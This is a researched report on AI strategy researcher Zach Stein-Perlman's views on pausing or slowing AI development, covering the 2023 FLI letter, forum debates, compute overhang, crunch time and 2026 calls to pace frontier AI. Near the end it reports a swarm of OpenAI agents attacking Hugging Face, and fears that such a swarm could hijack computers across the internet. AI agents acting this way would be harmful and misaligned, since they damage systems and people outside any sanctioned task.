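# Zach Stein-Perlman's public positions on AI pauses and slowdowns, 2022 to 2026

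## The 2023 pause letter and what sharing it shows

Zach Stein-Perlman is an AI strategy and governance researcher who has written publicly about whether, when and how to slow AI development. In 2023 they worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of advanced AI, and published long analyses of the question there and on internet forums. They then ran AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinised the companies building the most capable systems. On their profile at LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, Stein-Perlman now describes their work as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy. That means working out which projects deserve money from donors who give great weight to the long-run future.

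All of this work stems from a worry that some company will train an AI system capable of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). The danger is greatest if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Training a model means running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well, and "compute" is the processing power this takes. Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable models of their time.

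A pause is a halt to training AI above some level of capability or compute, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Stein-Perlman uses the broader term "slowing AI" for anything that delays progress toward AI that could cause an existential catastrophe. A pause is one way to try to slow AI, but a person can want slower AI and still think a particular pause is a bad idea. Much of the argument in 2023 was between people who held roughly that position.

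### Slowing AI before the letter

Until late 2022, people who feared extinction from AI seldom discussed deliberately slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this odd because the same people had spent a decade and a half on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet treated persuading others not to build a dangerous one as a fantasy. Grace, who also worked at AI Impacts, mostly wanted them to stop dismissing the idea, but also tentatively thought people should try to slow AI in the near term.

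Grace used the phrase broadly, to cover a fall in the general rate of progress (for example, if funding ran out), a shift of people and money from risky work to safer work, and a halt to a category of research until its safety was well established. The last of these most resembles a pause. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, thought this usage too loose and would have kept the term for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys the results. Brundage also pointed out that much of what Grace listed was ordinary AI policy already under way.

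Grace argued partly from history, pointing out that societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution or distaste, including human cloning, nuclear energy and early work on recombinant DNA. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed around 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases are decent evidence that restraint is possible but much weaker evidence that it is wise, and the vaccine ban looks like a mistake.

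The other part concerned races. A common objection held that if careful American labs slow down, careless ones or China will get there first. Grace replied with some simple two-player games. In the ordinary arms race each player starts with ten units of wealth, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever builds more takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", if anyone builds, both players lose all ten units, and a builder still pays the extra one. A third game mixes the two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. The payoffs to one player ("you") follow from those rules:

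| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better move in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. At even odds of destruction, the best move is to copy the other player, building if they build (−6 rather than −10) and holding off if they hold off (0 rather than −1). With these payoffs, that pattern holds for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%, so mutual restraint can be stable if each side trusts the other to keep to it. Grace acknowledged that the numbers were made up. But the games show that "someone else will build it" doesn't by itself justify racing, because the best move depends on how dangerous the thing is.

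Grace got a stranger result from a more elaborate model that assumed unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom (plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future), a rival was putting everything into capabilities, and half of any safety work one did would carry over to the rival. Even then, the best policy was to put everything into safety and lose the race, because making the likely winner half safe was worth more than a chance of winning. This result depends heavily on the 50% figure and would not hold if the rival ignored the safety work.

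Grace also conceded several points. If a lab or country can slow down for only a limited time, it might do better to do so later, when researchers have more advanced systems to study. A commenter called Sharmake, who mildly opposed slowdowns, quoted the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on two further problems. Delay lets computing power and better algorithms accumulate for a future misaligned system to exploit, and in practice it tends to slow the companies that care about safety more than others. Both worries became prominent again once there was an actual proposal to debate.

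Stein-Perlman said very little in the forum discussion of the essay. The forum user peterhartree (2022), in *Katja Grace*, posted a link to it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on 23 December 2022 Stein-Perlman added one comment: "See also discussion on LessWrong." They wrote nothing in the longer thread under Grace's own posting. Grace thanked them, in a list of more than two dozen people, "for discussion and/or encouragement". But the list also includes Shah, as well as Matthew Barnett, who argued against a moratorium a few months later, so being on it is a sign of having talked to Grace about the subject, not necessarily of agreement.

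### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, earlier that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange such a pause quickly.

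FLI also proposed how to use the pause. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on AI regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. This was a lot of work for six months. The call for a pause of "at least" six months allowed for a longer one, but the letter set no criteria for resuming training.

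Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed its request in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI said the pause would cover only the training of models larger than GPT-4, which very few organisations could do, and not all AI research or the use of products already on the market. It admitted that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested total training compute as a stand-in, so that a pause might apply to every training run above some threshold.

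Compute is a sensible measure for a verifiable pause because an outsider could in principle check it. But it changes the request a little, since under a compute threshold, a lab that found a better algorithm could still train a more powerful model on the same compute. FLI also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that labs would use the break to coordinate and that the letter would build political will.

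### Stein-Perlman's posts

Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the letter's text on the EA Forum early on 29 March, under the title *FLI open letter*, and on LessWrong the same day. Both were linkposts, the forums' name for posts that share something published elsewhere, so the "we" who "call on all AI labs" refers to FLI and the letter's signatories. Stein-Perlman added a list of eight prominent names, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He then made a few edits that linked to press coverage, an article in *Time* by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, FLI's answers and policy paper, and a separate open letter from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. He did not say in either post whether he thought the pause was a good idea.

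Stein-Perlman took no part in the EA Forum discussion under the letter. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller began his comment with "I signed and strongly support this open letter", and because it appears close below the letter, a hasty reader could mistake those words for Stein-Perlman's. Will Aldred had also signed and thought the letter good on balance. MaxRa was wary of spending reputation on something that might not be well thought through, and aqwalnut complained that FLI had given no reason for choosing six months or for stopping at GPT-4. Tristan Williams, who was inclined to defend the letter, found the mood on LessWrong quite brutal by comparison.

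The blog post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* describes many people responding publicly that week, some saying they had signed and others saying they had decided not to, with or without reasons. It is unconfirmed whether Stein-Perlman signed the letter or what they thought of it at the time. A name on the early list would have been weak evidence that the person had signed, because some people had maliciously added others to it before the official launch, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged.

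The posts show only that Stein-Perlman thought two communities concerned with AI risk should see the letter and kept the EA Forum page up to date. A supporter, an opponent or someone undecided could all have done the same with important news in their field. Reading the posts as an endorsement would also make Stein-Perlman's September 2023 doubts about particular pauses look like a change of mind, which they may not have been.

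### Wanting slower AI and doubting this pause

*Is it time for a pause?* (Kelsey Piper, 2023) shows how the two attitudes fit together. Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, wanted AI development to slow down immediately and then slow down further. Piper argued that existing models had finally become capable enough for useful experiments on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that more years with such models would help a lot. But Piper was unsure that the six-month pause FLI proposed would do any good.

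Some of the doubt was about whether a pause was the right request. Piper preferred that labs commit to outside audits of each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, with oversight before training. A pause is hard to enforce, and the least cooperative company can ignore a voluntary one. Piper thought a pause could change everything if labs used it to set up binding standards and good tests, but worried that if they just went back to work after six months, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show.

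Piper's more specific objection was that the pause would affect companies unevenly. Most labs could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so the pause might have constrained only OpenAI. Its rivals could spend the time building models of GPT-4's size. OpenAI would then come out of the pause with a smaller lead and more reason to hurry, perhaps with a bigger training run than it had planned. FLI responded to a related worry, that other countries would catch up, by saying that six months is too short for that. FLI may be right, but Piper's objection doesn't depend on anyone catching up, only on OpenAI hurrying because its lead has shrunk.

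How much this matters depends on facts that outsiders could not see in April 2023, such as how close OpenAI's competitors were and whether OpenAI planned to start a larger run in those months. If it had no such plan, the pause would have set OpenAI back very little, but it would also have had little benefit. The objection is also weaker if rivals agree to their own limits, which is roughly what Piper had in mind in asking for a policy that burdens every player.

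In the comments on Piper's essay, the forum user Lizka shared another argument, from a Twitter thread by Matthew Barnett. During a ban on large training runs, chips keep improving and companies still have the money to buy them. When the ban ends, a lab can jump to a far larger run than anyone has tried, and researchers lose the chance to test safety methods on gradually stronger models. People call this room for a sudden jump a compute overhang (or hardware overhang). Barnett argued that the longer the ban, the larger the jump. A government could in theory lift the limit gradually, but Barnett thought a war or another emergency might end it suddenly. The effect of a six-month halt should be fairly small, and the argument is much stronger against the long moratorium that some of the letter's supporters really wanted.

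Piper thought the pause that matters most would come later, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and that stopping in 2023 was mainly worth it if it helped people prepare for that moment. Stein-Perlman set out that spring to analyse slowdowns in general terms, including whose progress they hold back and what happens when they end.

Miller replied to Piper that the letter's main benefit was public awareness. In Miller's view, it had made AI safety something that politicians and journalists could discuss without mockery, and this was probably worth much more than the six-month pause itself. Another commenter, finnhambly, saw the value of the publicity but thought the proposal was bad policy. On either view, there was good reason to share the letter, whatever one thought of stopping at GPT-4.

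## Stein-Perlman's general analysis of when slowing AI helps

On 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after posting the FLI letter, Stein-Perlman published *Slowing AI: Foundations*, a long LessWrong post about slowdowns in general, along with a reading list. Shorter posts followed until September. Stein-Perlman collected them in a sequence called *Slowing AI* and rated the first three posts important, the next three good, and the last three bad. Stein-Perlman considers *Foundations* by far the best source on considerations relevant to slowing AI.

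*Foundations* starts from the claim that, all else equal, delaying powerful AI lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman made this claim only about "current margins", so it doesn't mean that waiting forever would be best. Ways of slowing AI usually have side effects, which Stein-Perlman thought sometimes matter more than the delay, so most of the post covers 22 variables that an intervention could change, for better or worse. Stein-Perlman also thought most AI systems were much less risky than the kinds they wanted to slow.

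### Total time and time near the end

Extra time lets researchers do more alignment work and gives labs longer to start taking the risk seriously. It also gives governments time to act, though in April Stein-Perlman was unsure whether that would help or hurt. Stein-Perlman expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow so fast that reducing it slightly would cause little delay. If compute grows tenfold a year, for example, halving the compute available to every lab sets them all back by less than four months. This fast growth was a forecast, and Stein-Perlman noted that the largest runs seemed to have grown little since 2017.

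In *Slowing AI: Crunch time* (2023), Stein-Perlman argued that extra time is worth more shortly before dangerous systems arrive than it is now. By then safety researchers would have more powerful models to work with and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. More people in labs and governments would be worried enough to act. A lab could also spend the extra time and money, or accept the lower performance, needed to make a particular system safe (the "alignment tax"), which it can't do before it has the system. But many more people would be trying to influence AI by then, and the world might be changing much faster. Stein-Perlman concluded that, roughly speaking, later time is more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for one particular goal.

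A commenter in the wider forum debate guessed that a year with pretty advanced AI would help the safety field maybe ten times as much as a year with the models of the time. The same commenter gave a good reason to doubt this, which is that researchers have to discard bad theories and work out better ones in sequence, so early years may matter a lot. Whether the guess is right depends largely on how much of alignment research needs experiments on strong models.

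### Who slows down

Stein-Perlman thought that slowing AI now mostly doesn't use up the chance to slow it later. If governments adopt policies that slow dangerous AI, similar policies become more likely in future. Lead time is the exception. If a lab nine months ahead of its nearest rival stops for six months now, it may have only three months left to make a dangerous system safe before the rival builds one too.

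A lot depends on which labs a policy slows. A temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) would let labs behind the frontier catch up. Raising the price of compute would slow all labs about equally. Slowing the spread of ideas between labs would hurt the ones behind most, because they have more to learn from the others.

Stein-Perlman called a world more "multipolar" if more labs are near the frontier and the leads between them are smaller, and thought multipolarity made things worse. A lab with a small lead can't slow down for long without falling behind, and it is harder for many labs to agree to slow down. Multipolarity may also encourage racing, though Stein-Perlman admitted that racing between labs is poorly understood.

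Labs also differ in how careful they are. A safer lab can still cause a catastrophe, but Stein-Perlman thought it more likely to slow down near the end, accept the alignment tax and deploy its systems cautiously. A policy that mainly slows careful labs therefore makes a careless one more likely to build the dangerous system. Sharmake had quoted the same worry from Rohin Shah in reply to Grace.

Coordination could help because labs face a problem similar to the prisoner's dilemma. No lab wants to slow down alone, but each would rather all of them slow down than none. In *Stopping dangerous AI*, an unfinished draft from May 2023, Stein-Perlman suggested that labs commit in advance to slow down near the end and find ways to show each other selected parts of their work. Sharing the benefits of powerful AI could also reduce the incentive to race. But it is unclear whether a slowdown makes any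 of this easier. It gives labs time to reach agreements, but it may also bring more labs to the frontier and change which ones lead. If the current leaders are better than average, changing them is probably bad.

Stein-Perlman also thought that slowing Western labs relative to Chinese ones would probably be bad, and that two Western labs would coordinate more easily than a Western lab and a Chinese one. Stein-Perlman wrote that the West would ideally go faster now and much slower later. But nobody can simply choose to slow down later, so they thought speeding up now was generally harmful.

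Waiting is also risky because it leaves more time for people to misuse AI, and for great-power war or other dangerous technologies to do harm, before powerful AI can help with those problems. Slowing AI may also raise tension between great powers. Stein-Perlman included these risks in *Foundations* but did not estimate their size, and someone who thinks they are large should want a shorter delay.

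### The shorter list of September 2023

Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI*, posted on 17 September 2023, cut the list to four variables: the time until someone deploys a critical system, the length of "crunch time", the safety of the labs that develop critical systems, and how inclined labs are to coordinate or avoid racing. A critical system is one whose deployment would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned, or could prevent one if it were aligned. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that real systems won't divide so neatly.

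The essay still treats multipolarity and the American lead as factors in coordination, which is plausibly easier with a few leading labs that trust each other and are in the same country. It leaves out misuse and non-AI risks. Stein-Perlman said in a footnote that non-AI risks would be a reason to want powerful AI sooner, but that they were ignoring this. The short list is therefore biased towards delay, and a reader who worries about nuclear war or engineered pandemics would have to add those risks back.

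The meaning of "crunch time" also changed. In *Foundations* it vaguely means the periods when people understand the strategic situation, have good opportunities to act and have powerful models to study. In the September essay it means the time near critical systems, before anyone deploys them. If a lab came close to building a critical system and nobody noticed, that would be crunch time in the September sense but hardly in the *Foundations* sense. So lengthening crunch time in the September sense doesn't guarantee the benefits that make late time valuable in *Foundations*.

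Stein-Perlman did not think crunch time had started in September 2023. They expected to be able to predict it fairly well about a year ahead, based on AI systems showing nearly dangerous capabilities. The forum user Greg_Colbourn replied that it had already begun, because the next generation of models might be critical and researchers were still struggling to interpret models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. If he was right, there was little reason to save lead time for later. Another commenter doubted that new systems could ever help with the hardest parts of alignment, because people without the expertise can't tell which AI assistants to trust. A third asked for criteria that would show when crunch time had begun, which Stein-Perlman's remark about nearly dangerous capabilities doesn't really provide.

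One can use the four variables to work out whether each effect of a policy is good or bad, but not how large it is. Suppose a policy adds fourteen months of ordinary time and takes two months off crunch time. The policy helps if a month of crunch time is worth three ordinary months, but does harm if it is worth ten, as the commenter's guess would suggest. Stein-Perlman did not give a ratio. They also did not cover which interventions are realistic, though they called that question vital for deciding what to do.

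### What happens when a compute cap ends

Several of these worries come up together when a government limits training compute for a while and then stops. In *Foundations*, Stein-Perlman illustrated this with a lab that would normally increase its training compute tenfold each year but may only double it under a cap. Over three years, those rates give the following multiples of the starting level:

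| Years under the cap | Without the cap | With the cap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 times |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 25 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 125 times |

This gap is the compute overhang that Barnett had warned about, though the term has no agreed meaning. For *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman asked friends what the related phrase "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered that concept useless and preferred to measure overhang by how quickly labs could scale up the largest training runs.

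In the example, the lab catches up quickly only if it is technically able to scale up that fast and it escapes the cap, either because the government drops the cap or because the lab breaks the rules or moves out of the government's reach. The size of the gap doesn't matter if the cap holds.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts in September 2023, Stein-Perlman considered how much of the gap a lab would close once a cap ended, and compared two simple models. In the first, the lab returns to the curve it would have followed without the cap. After a three-year cap, it would grow 1,250-fold in the next year, to 10,000 times the original level. In the second, growth resumes at the old rate, so the lab reaches only 80 times the original level by then and stays about two years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

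They did have reasons to expect labs to catch up only partly. Labs learn from each training run, so a very large one goes better if the lab has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. More capable AI also brings in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and may speed up research directly. A lab under a cap misses some of this and doesn't get it back when the cap is lifted. Money alone also didn't seem to explain how fast labs scaled up. In April 2023 Stein-Perlman put the compute for a language model's final training run at about $40 million, a tiny sum for technology companies worth around $1 trillion, and was puzzled that nobody had done a run costing $1 billion.

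The two models also differ on what happens to a leading lab that pauses alone. If the lab can return to its old curve, it has an overhang but keeps most of its lead. If growth only resumes at the old rate, the lab has no overhang but loses as much time as it paused. So the two common objections to such a pause, that it causes a sudden jump later and that it wastes the leader's head start, can't both fully apply.

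Stein-Perlman thought it plausible but far from inevitable that a cap would end suddenly. It might expire on a set date, a court might strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough might frighten the government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a cap to plan what comes after it, ideally audits of training runs with safety tests, or a limit that rises gradually. Barnett worried that an emergency might end even a gradual limit. Stein-Perlman called the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong", because it doesn't apply to measures such as making compute more expensive.

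Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for historical cases of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and resumed in earnest only in 1963, when someone put a jet engine in a car. Records then rose very quickly for two years but never quite got back to the old trend. This is only modest evidence that full catch-up is rare, because few technologies have had an outside ban imposed and then completely lifted. One of Heninger's explanations, that governments tend to extend temporary bans, concerns only whether a cap would end suddenly and doesn't show how fast labs could scale up if it did.

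*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, argues that training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, once took 90–99% of training compute, and using more compute for it reliably produced stronger models. Labs now also rely heavily on other methods, such as extra training in reasoning. A 125-fold gap in compute may therefore correspond to a smaller or larger gap in capability than people would have assumed in 2023.

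### The American lead and how safe the labs were

If a cap applies only in the United States, labs elsewhere can keep going. Stein-Perlman considered this problem in *Cruxes on US lead for some domain AI regulation*, published on 10 September 2023, which often uses "China" to mean any foreign country. The damage from slowing American labs depends on how far behind foreign labs are, whether they can get enough chips to catch up, and how much less safe they are. Stein-Perlman's impression was that leading American labs were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones, and that China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. Stein-Perlman did not know how far the United States could apply its rules abroad, or whether an American lab could escape them by moving.

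Some regulation avoids this problem. Rules on incident reporting or liability needn't slow any lab down, and restricting the publication of research would slow foreign labs more than American ones. Rules that only require what leading labs already do wouldn't slow those labs either, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that such rules wouldn't make the labs much safer. Stein-Perlman guessed that the US government should avoid slowing the leading labs much. They would change their mind if foreign labs turned out to be further behind, or the leading labs less safe, than they believed.

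That guess relies on two premises from Stein-Perlman's September essay, that the leading labs seemed "luckily safety-conscious" and "luckily concentrated in America". Stein-Perlman named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic as the leaders. (DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google.) Stein-Perlman added that this luck matters only if the same labs are still ahead when dangerous AI is near. In a forum exchange about a pause, they gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within nine years and expected those three labs to keep a small lead over others such as Meta.

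Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the evidence about safety was thin. In *Foundations* they wrote that the leaders of the three companies "seem pretty reasonable as far as I know", but added in a footnote that anyone would find it useful to seem reasonable, that Stein-Perlman didn't know much about these people, and that they were open to evidence of unreasonableness. They thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was probably making some small mistakes and might someday make large ones. The May draft gave slightly firmer evidence. The leading labs were holding back some risky research to varying degrees, and OpenAI had a "stop-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to human-level AI first and to help it instead. OpenAI had never had to keep this promise, but Stein-Perlman called the clause a first step towards labs slowing down together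 near the end.

The American lead in AI may now be slim. *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (Axios, 2026) cites a Commerce Department analysis of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. By Stein-Perlman's 2023 reasoning, a smaller lead makes it riskier for the United States to slow its own labs only if those labs are safer than the ones that would overtake them.

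## Judgements on specific pauses, treaties and regulations

Stein-Perlman wrote the September 2023 essay for an EA Forum debate about whether to push for a pause. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had invited researchers and campaigners to take part. The forum's index, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, dates the first contributions to 16 September, the day before Stein-Perlman's.

All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reported in *Pause For Thought* that they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one could work or whether it would make things better. The organisers found nobody to defend the six-month pause that FLI's letter had requested, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought people had signed it as a compromise between the positions they really held.

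### The seven verdicts

In *How to think about slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman applied the essay's four variables to seven scenarios, while most other contributors argued for or against some kind of pause.

| Scenario | Verdict | What it gains | What it costs or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and crunch time is longer | Almost nothing |
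| All leading labs slow together during crunch time | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and crunch time is longer | None given |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Labs everywhere stop acting unsafely | It may collapse, leaving faster progress spread over more labs and countries |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Labs within its reach stop acting unsafely | Labs beyond its reach may take over the frontier |
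| One safety-conscious leading lab slows alone now | Bad | A slight delay | The lab loses its influence over how dangerous AI turns out |
| All leading labs slow together now | Bad | A delay | The labs use up lead time they will need later |
| US moratorium now | Bad | A slight delay if short, a longer one if long | If short, faster progress afterwards and more, less safe leading labs; if long, labs elsewhere overtake |

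Nobody can bring about uniform slowing, so it serves as a standard of comparison. Stein-Perlman's high rating of the treaty depends heavily on the assumption that it would be "strong", with a good definition of dangerous AI and strong verification. It is hard to disagree that a treaty with both would be great, but the rating is much less informative about a treaty that governments might actually sign.

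The two scenarios in which all the leading labs slow together differ only in timing, but Stein-Perlman considered one great and the other bad. In crunch time, Stein-Perlman wanted the labs to hold back until waiting was as risky as going ahead, and then deploy their critical systems. Waiting might become that risky if, for example, a careless lab was about to finish its own critical system. Stein-Perlman liked this slowdown best among those that labs could arrange themselves, and it would delay deployment rather than stop it permanently.

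### Spending a lead

The judgements against labs slowing down immediately rest on the idea that a lab can use each month of its lead only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab working at full speed would finish a critical system 12 months before its only serious rival. If it uses six months of that lead by slowing down now, it will have six left to use when it is close to building dangerous systems.

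| What the leading lab does | First critical system | Extra time near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never slows | Month 36 | None |
| Slows for 6 months now and never again | Month 42 | None |
| Slows for 6 months now and 6 near the end | Month 48 | 6 months |
| Slows for 12 months near the end | Month 48 | 12 months |

The last two plans delay the first critical system equally, because the rival sets the deadline. Slowing early only moves six months from the end, when Stein-Perlman thought time was most valuable, to the present. The same reasoning applies to a group of leading labs and its lead over everyone else.

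But if the lab will race to the end anyway, slowing now delays the critical system by six months without shortening crunch time. The verdict therefore depends on leading labs being willing to slow down later. OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise was some evidence that they would be, though Alexander wrote that labs' promises of this kind had "varying levels of believability".

The illustration also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Stein-Perlman noted that labs learn from each other's published research, products and leaks, so a pause by the leader should slow the rival a little too. They also thought that coordinating once may make it easier to coordinate again, which is a reason for leading labs to slow together now, but they still judged that scenario bad.

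Alexander included Stein-Perlman's points in a category called the "Surgical Pause", in which the leader stops just before dangerous AI arrives and for no longer than its lead allows. For example, if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. The obvious weakness of this approach is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is.

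### Partial success

Stein-Perlman had given a shorter answer about pauses a month before the debate. On 15 August 2023, Yanni Kyriacos asked the EA Forum in *Am I taking crazy pills?* why its members weren't pushing for an indefinite pause on AI capabilities. Kyriacos meant a halt until developers could prove that the chance of an existential catastrophe was below about 0.1%.

Stein-Perlman replied the next day, citing "messy practical reasons". They agreed with another user, Larks, that most people worried about AI would press a magic button to slow dangerous AI. Without such a button, they said, a slowdown would be hard to get, and a partly successful one could be worse than nothing. Stein-Perlman thought a slowdown would be "likely net-negative" if it wasn't global, ended too early, was easy to evade, or mainly held back cautious or leading labs. They asked for more specific proposals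 that said who would pause and under what rules.

Kyriacos answered that the leading labs were far ahead and that powerful AI was only about ten years away, so there was less reason to fear that others would catch up. In this exchange, on 20 August, Stein-Perlman gave a similar timeline, with a 50% chance of human-level AI within nine years, but the two disagreed about the size of the labs' lead.

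Kyriacos also worried that Stein-Perlman was demanding a perfect strategy from the start, when they might be able to build on a moderate early success. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was possible. They were relatively excited about early successes that would lead to global monitoring of compute and oversight of large training runs, perhaps with a cap on compute. The oversight would include evaluating models for dangerous capabilities or signs of misalignment. Stein-Perlman feared that most "pause-flavored" successes wouldn't lead to these measures, but didn't explain why.

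The "strong US regulation" in the September essay is roughly this regime applied in one country. It would focus on large training runs and impose a compute ceiling, evaluations during training, or both. If a model failed an evaluation, the lab would have to stop the run until it could ensure that the model was safe. Stein-Perlman was therefore willing to have the government halt training. A moratorium would go further and halt every run above some level, regardless of test results.

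Stein-Perlman also made an exception for a short moratorium "succeeded by a strong policy regime". Some people in the debate wanted exactly that. David Manheim, for example, proposed a regulator for frontier models, and by Alexander's account a pause could last just until the regulator was running. After the debate, Manheim thought many opponents of a pause had argued against something its supporters weren't proposing. The verdict of "bad" is most convincing against a moratorium with nothing planned to follow it.

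Stein-Perlman also had doubts about the regulation they called "good". They warned that a ceiling on compute mainly slows the leading labs and could do net harm, yet allowed for one in the regulation they favoured. They also thought the regulation would probably be net-negative if labs beyond its reach came to drive progress. That is more likely if powerful AI is far off, because those labs would have longer to catch up. Short timelines like Stein-Perlman's therefore strengthen the case for American regulation.

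### How a pause might lead to a treaty

Manheim, who had commented on a draft of the essay, objected that all seven scenarios were end states and left out who acts and how negotiations go, even though in politics the process determines the outcome. Stein-Perlman "totally" agreed that thinking about end states wasn't enough, but called it a necessary first step that brings out real disagreements.

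Greg_Colbourn used Manheim's point to defend a US moratorium, arguing that international treaties could build on it as a precedent and that the United States was probably at least a year or two ahead, so it could go first. Stein-Perlman agreed that domestic policy can lead to international law and said this "should be a consideration". The concession is significant because the reasons Stein-Perlman gave for rating a moratorium "bad" leave out the chance that it leads to the kind of treaty they rated "great". If that chance is substantial, the verdict could change. But a moratorium that visibly achieved nothing could make a treaty harder to get.

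Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would last too long. Supposedly temporary moratoria have become permanent before, as with above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. He expected an indefinite pause either to collapse, releasing a compute overhang, or to need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it. He therefore opposed most forms of pause but would consider a licensing system. Stein-Perlman shared the worry about collapse but didn't see the power needed to enforce a treaty as a drawback.

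In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose opposed even a global pause, arguing that enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Alexander found this fear silly, arguing that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work. If Alexander is right, a weak treaty is the more likely problem, and Stein-Perlman's verdict on a strong treaty offers little guidance about a weak one.

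Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, wanted campaigners to take the case for a pause to the public. Elmore argued that most people in Western countries already dislike AI and that democracies respond to such feelings. Stein-Perlman's method can't be used to judge whether such a campaign is worthwhile, because it starts from a slowdown that has already happened. The two probably disagreed more about whether demanding a pause was a good way to start than about whether it would be good to stop dangerous AI everywhere.

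### Whether crunch time had begun

Most of these judgements depend on whether dangerous systems are near. Greg_Colbourn, who thought crunch time had already begun, asked Stein-Perlman which predictors had not yet been triggered.

Stein-Perlman replied that "crunch time" in the essay mostly meant a time shortly before critical systems "in which alignment research is much more productive". Those two conditions might not coincide, since the next model could be critical even if researchers were learning little more from current models than from older ones. Greg_Colbourn expected something like this, and thought labs should build nothing more advanced until researchers understood the inner workings of the models they already had. Stein-Perlman named no predictors in reply, so in 2023 the two had no agreed way to settle the matter.

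In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that those companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported a slightly lower count on 28 July. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

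In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying alignment risks in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 a gold mine for alignment research and believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

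This is very close to Stein-Perlman's argument that time is worth more later. Amodei had a stake in the question, since a pause in 2023 would have bound his own company, but he was also well placed to know what researchers were learning from its models.

Amodei was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That looks like the kind of nearly dangerous capability that Stein-Perlman had expected to give about a year's warning of crunch time. But Amodei was describing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, well short of an existential catastrophe, so his warning doesn't prove that critical systems are a year away.

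### The 2023 verdicts and the 2026 proposals

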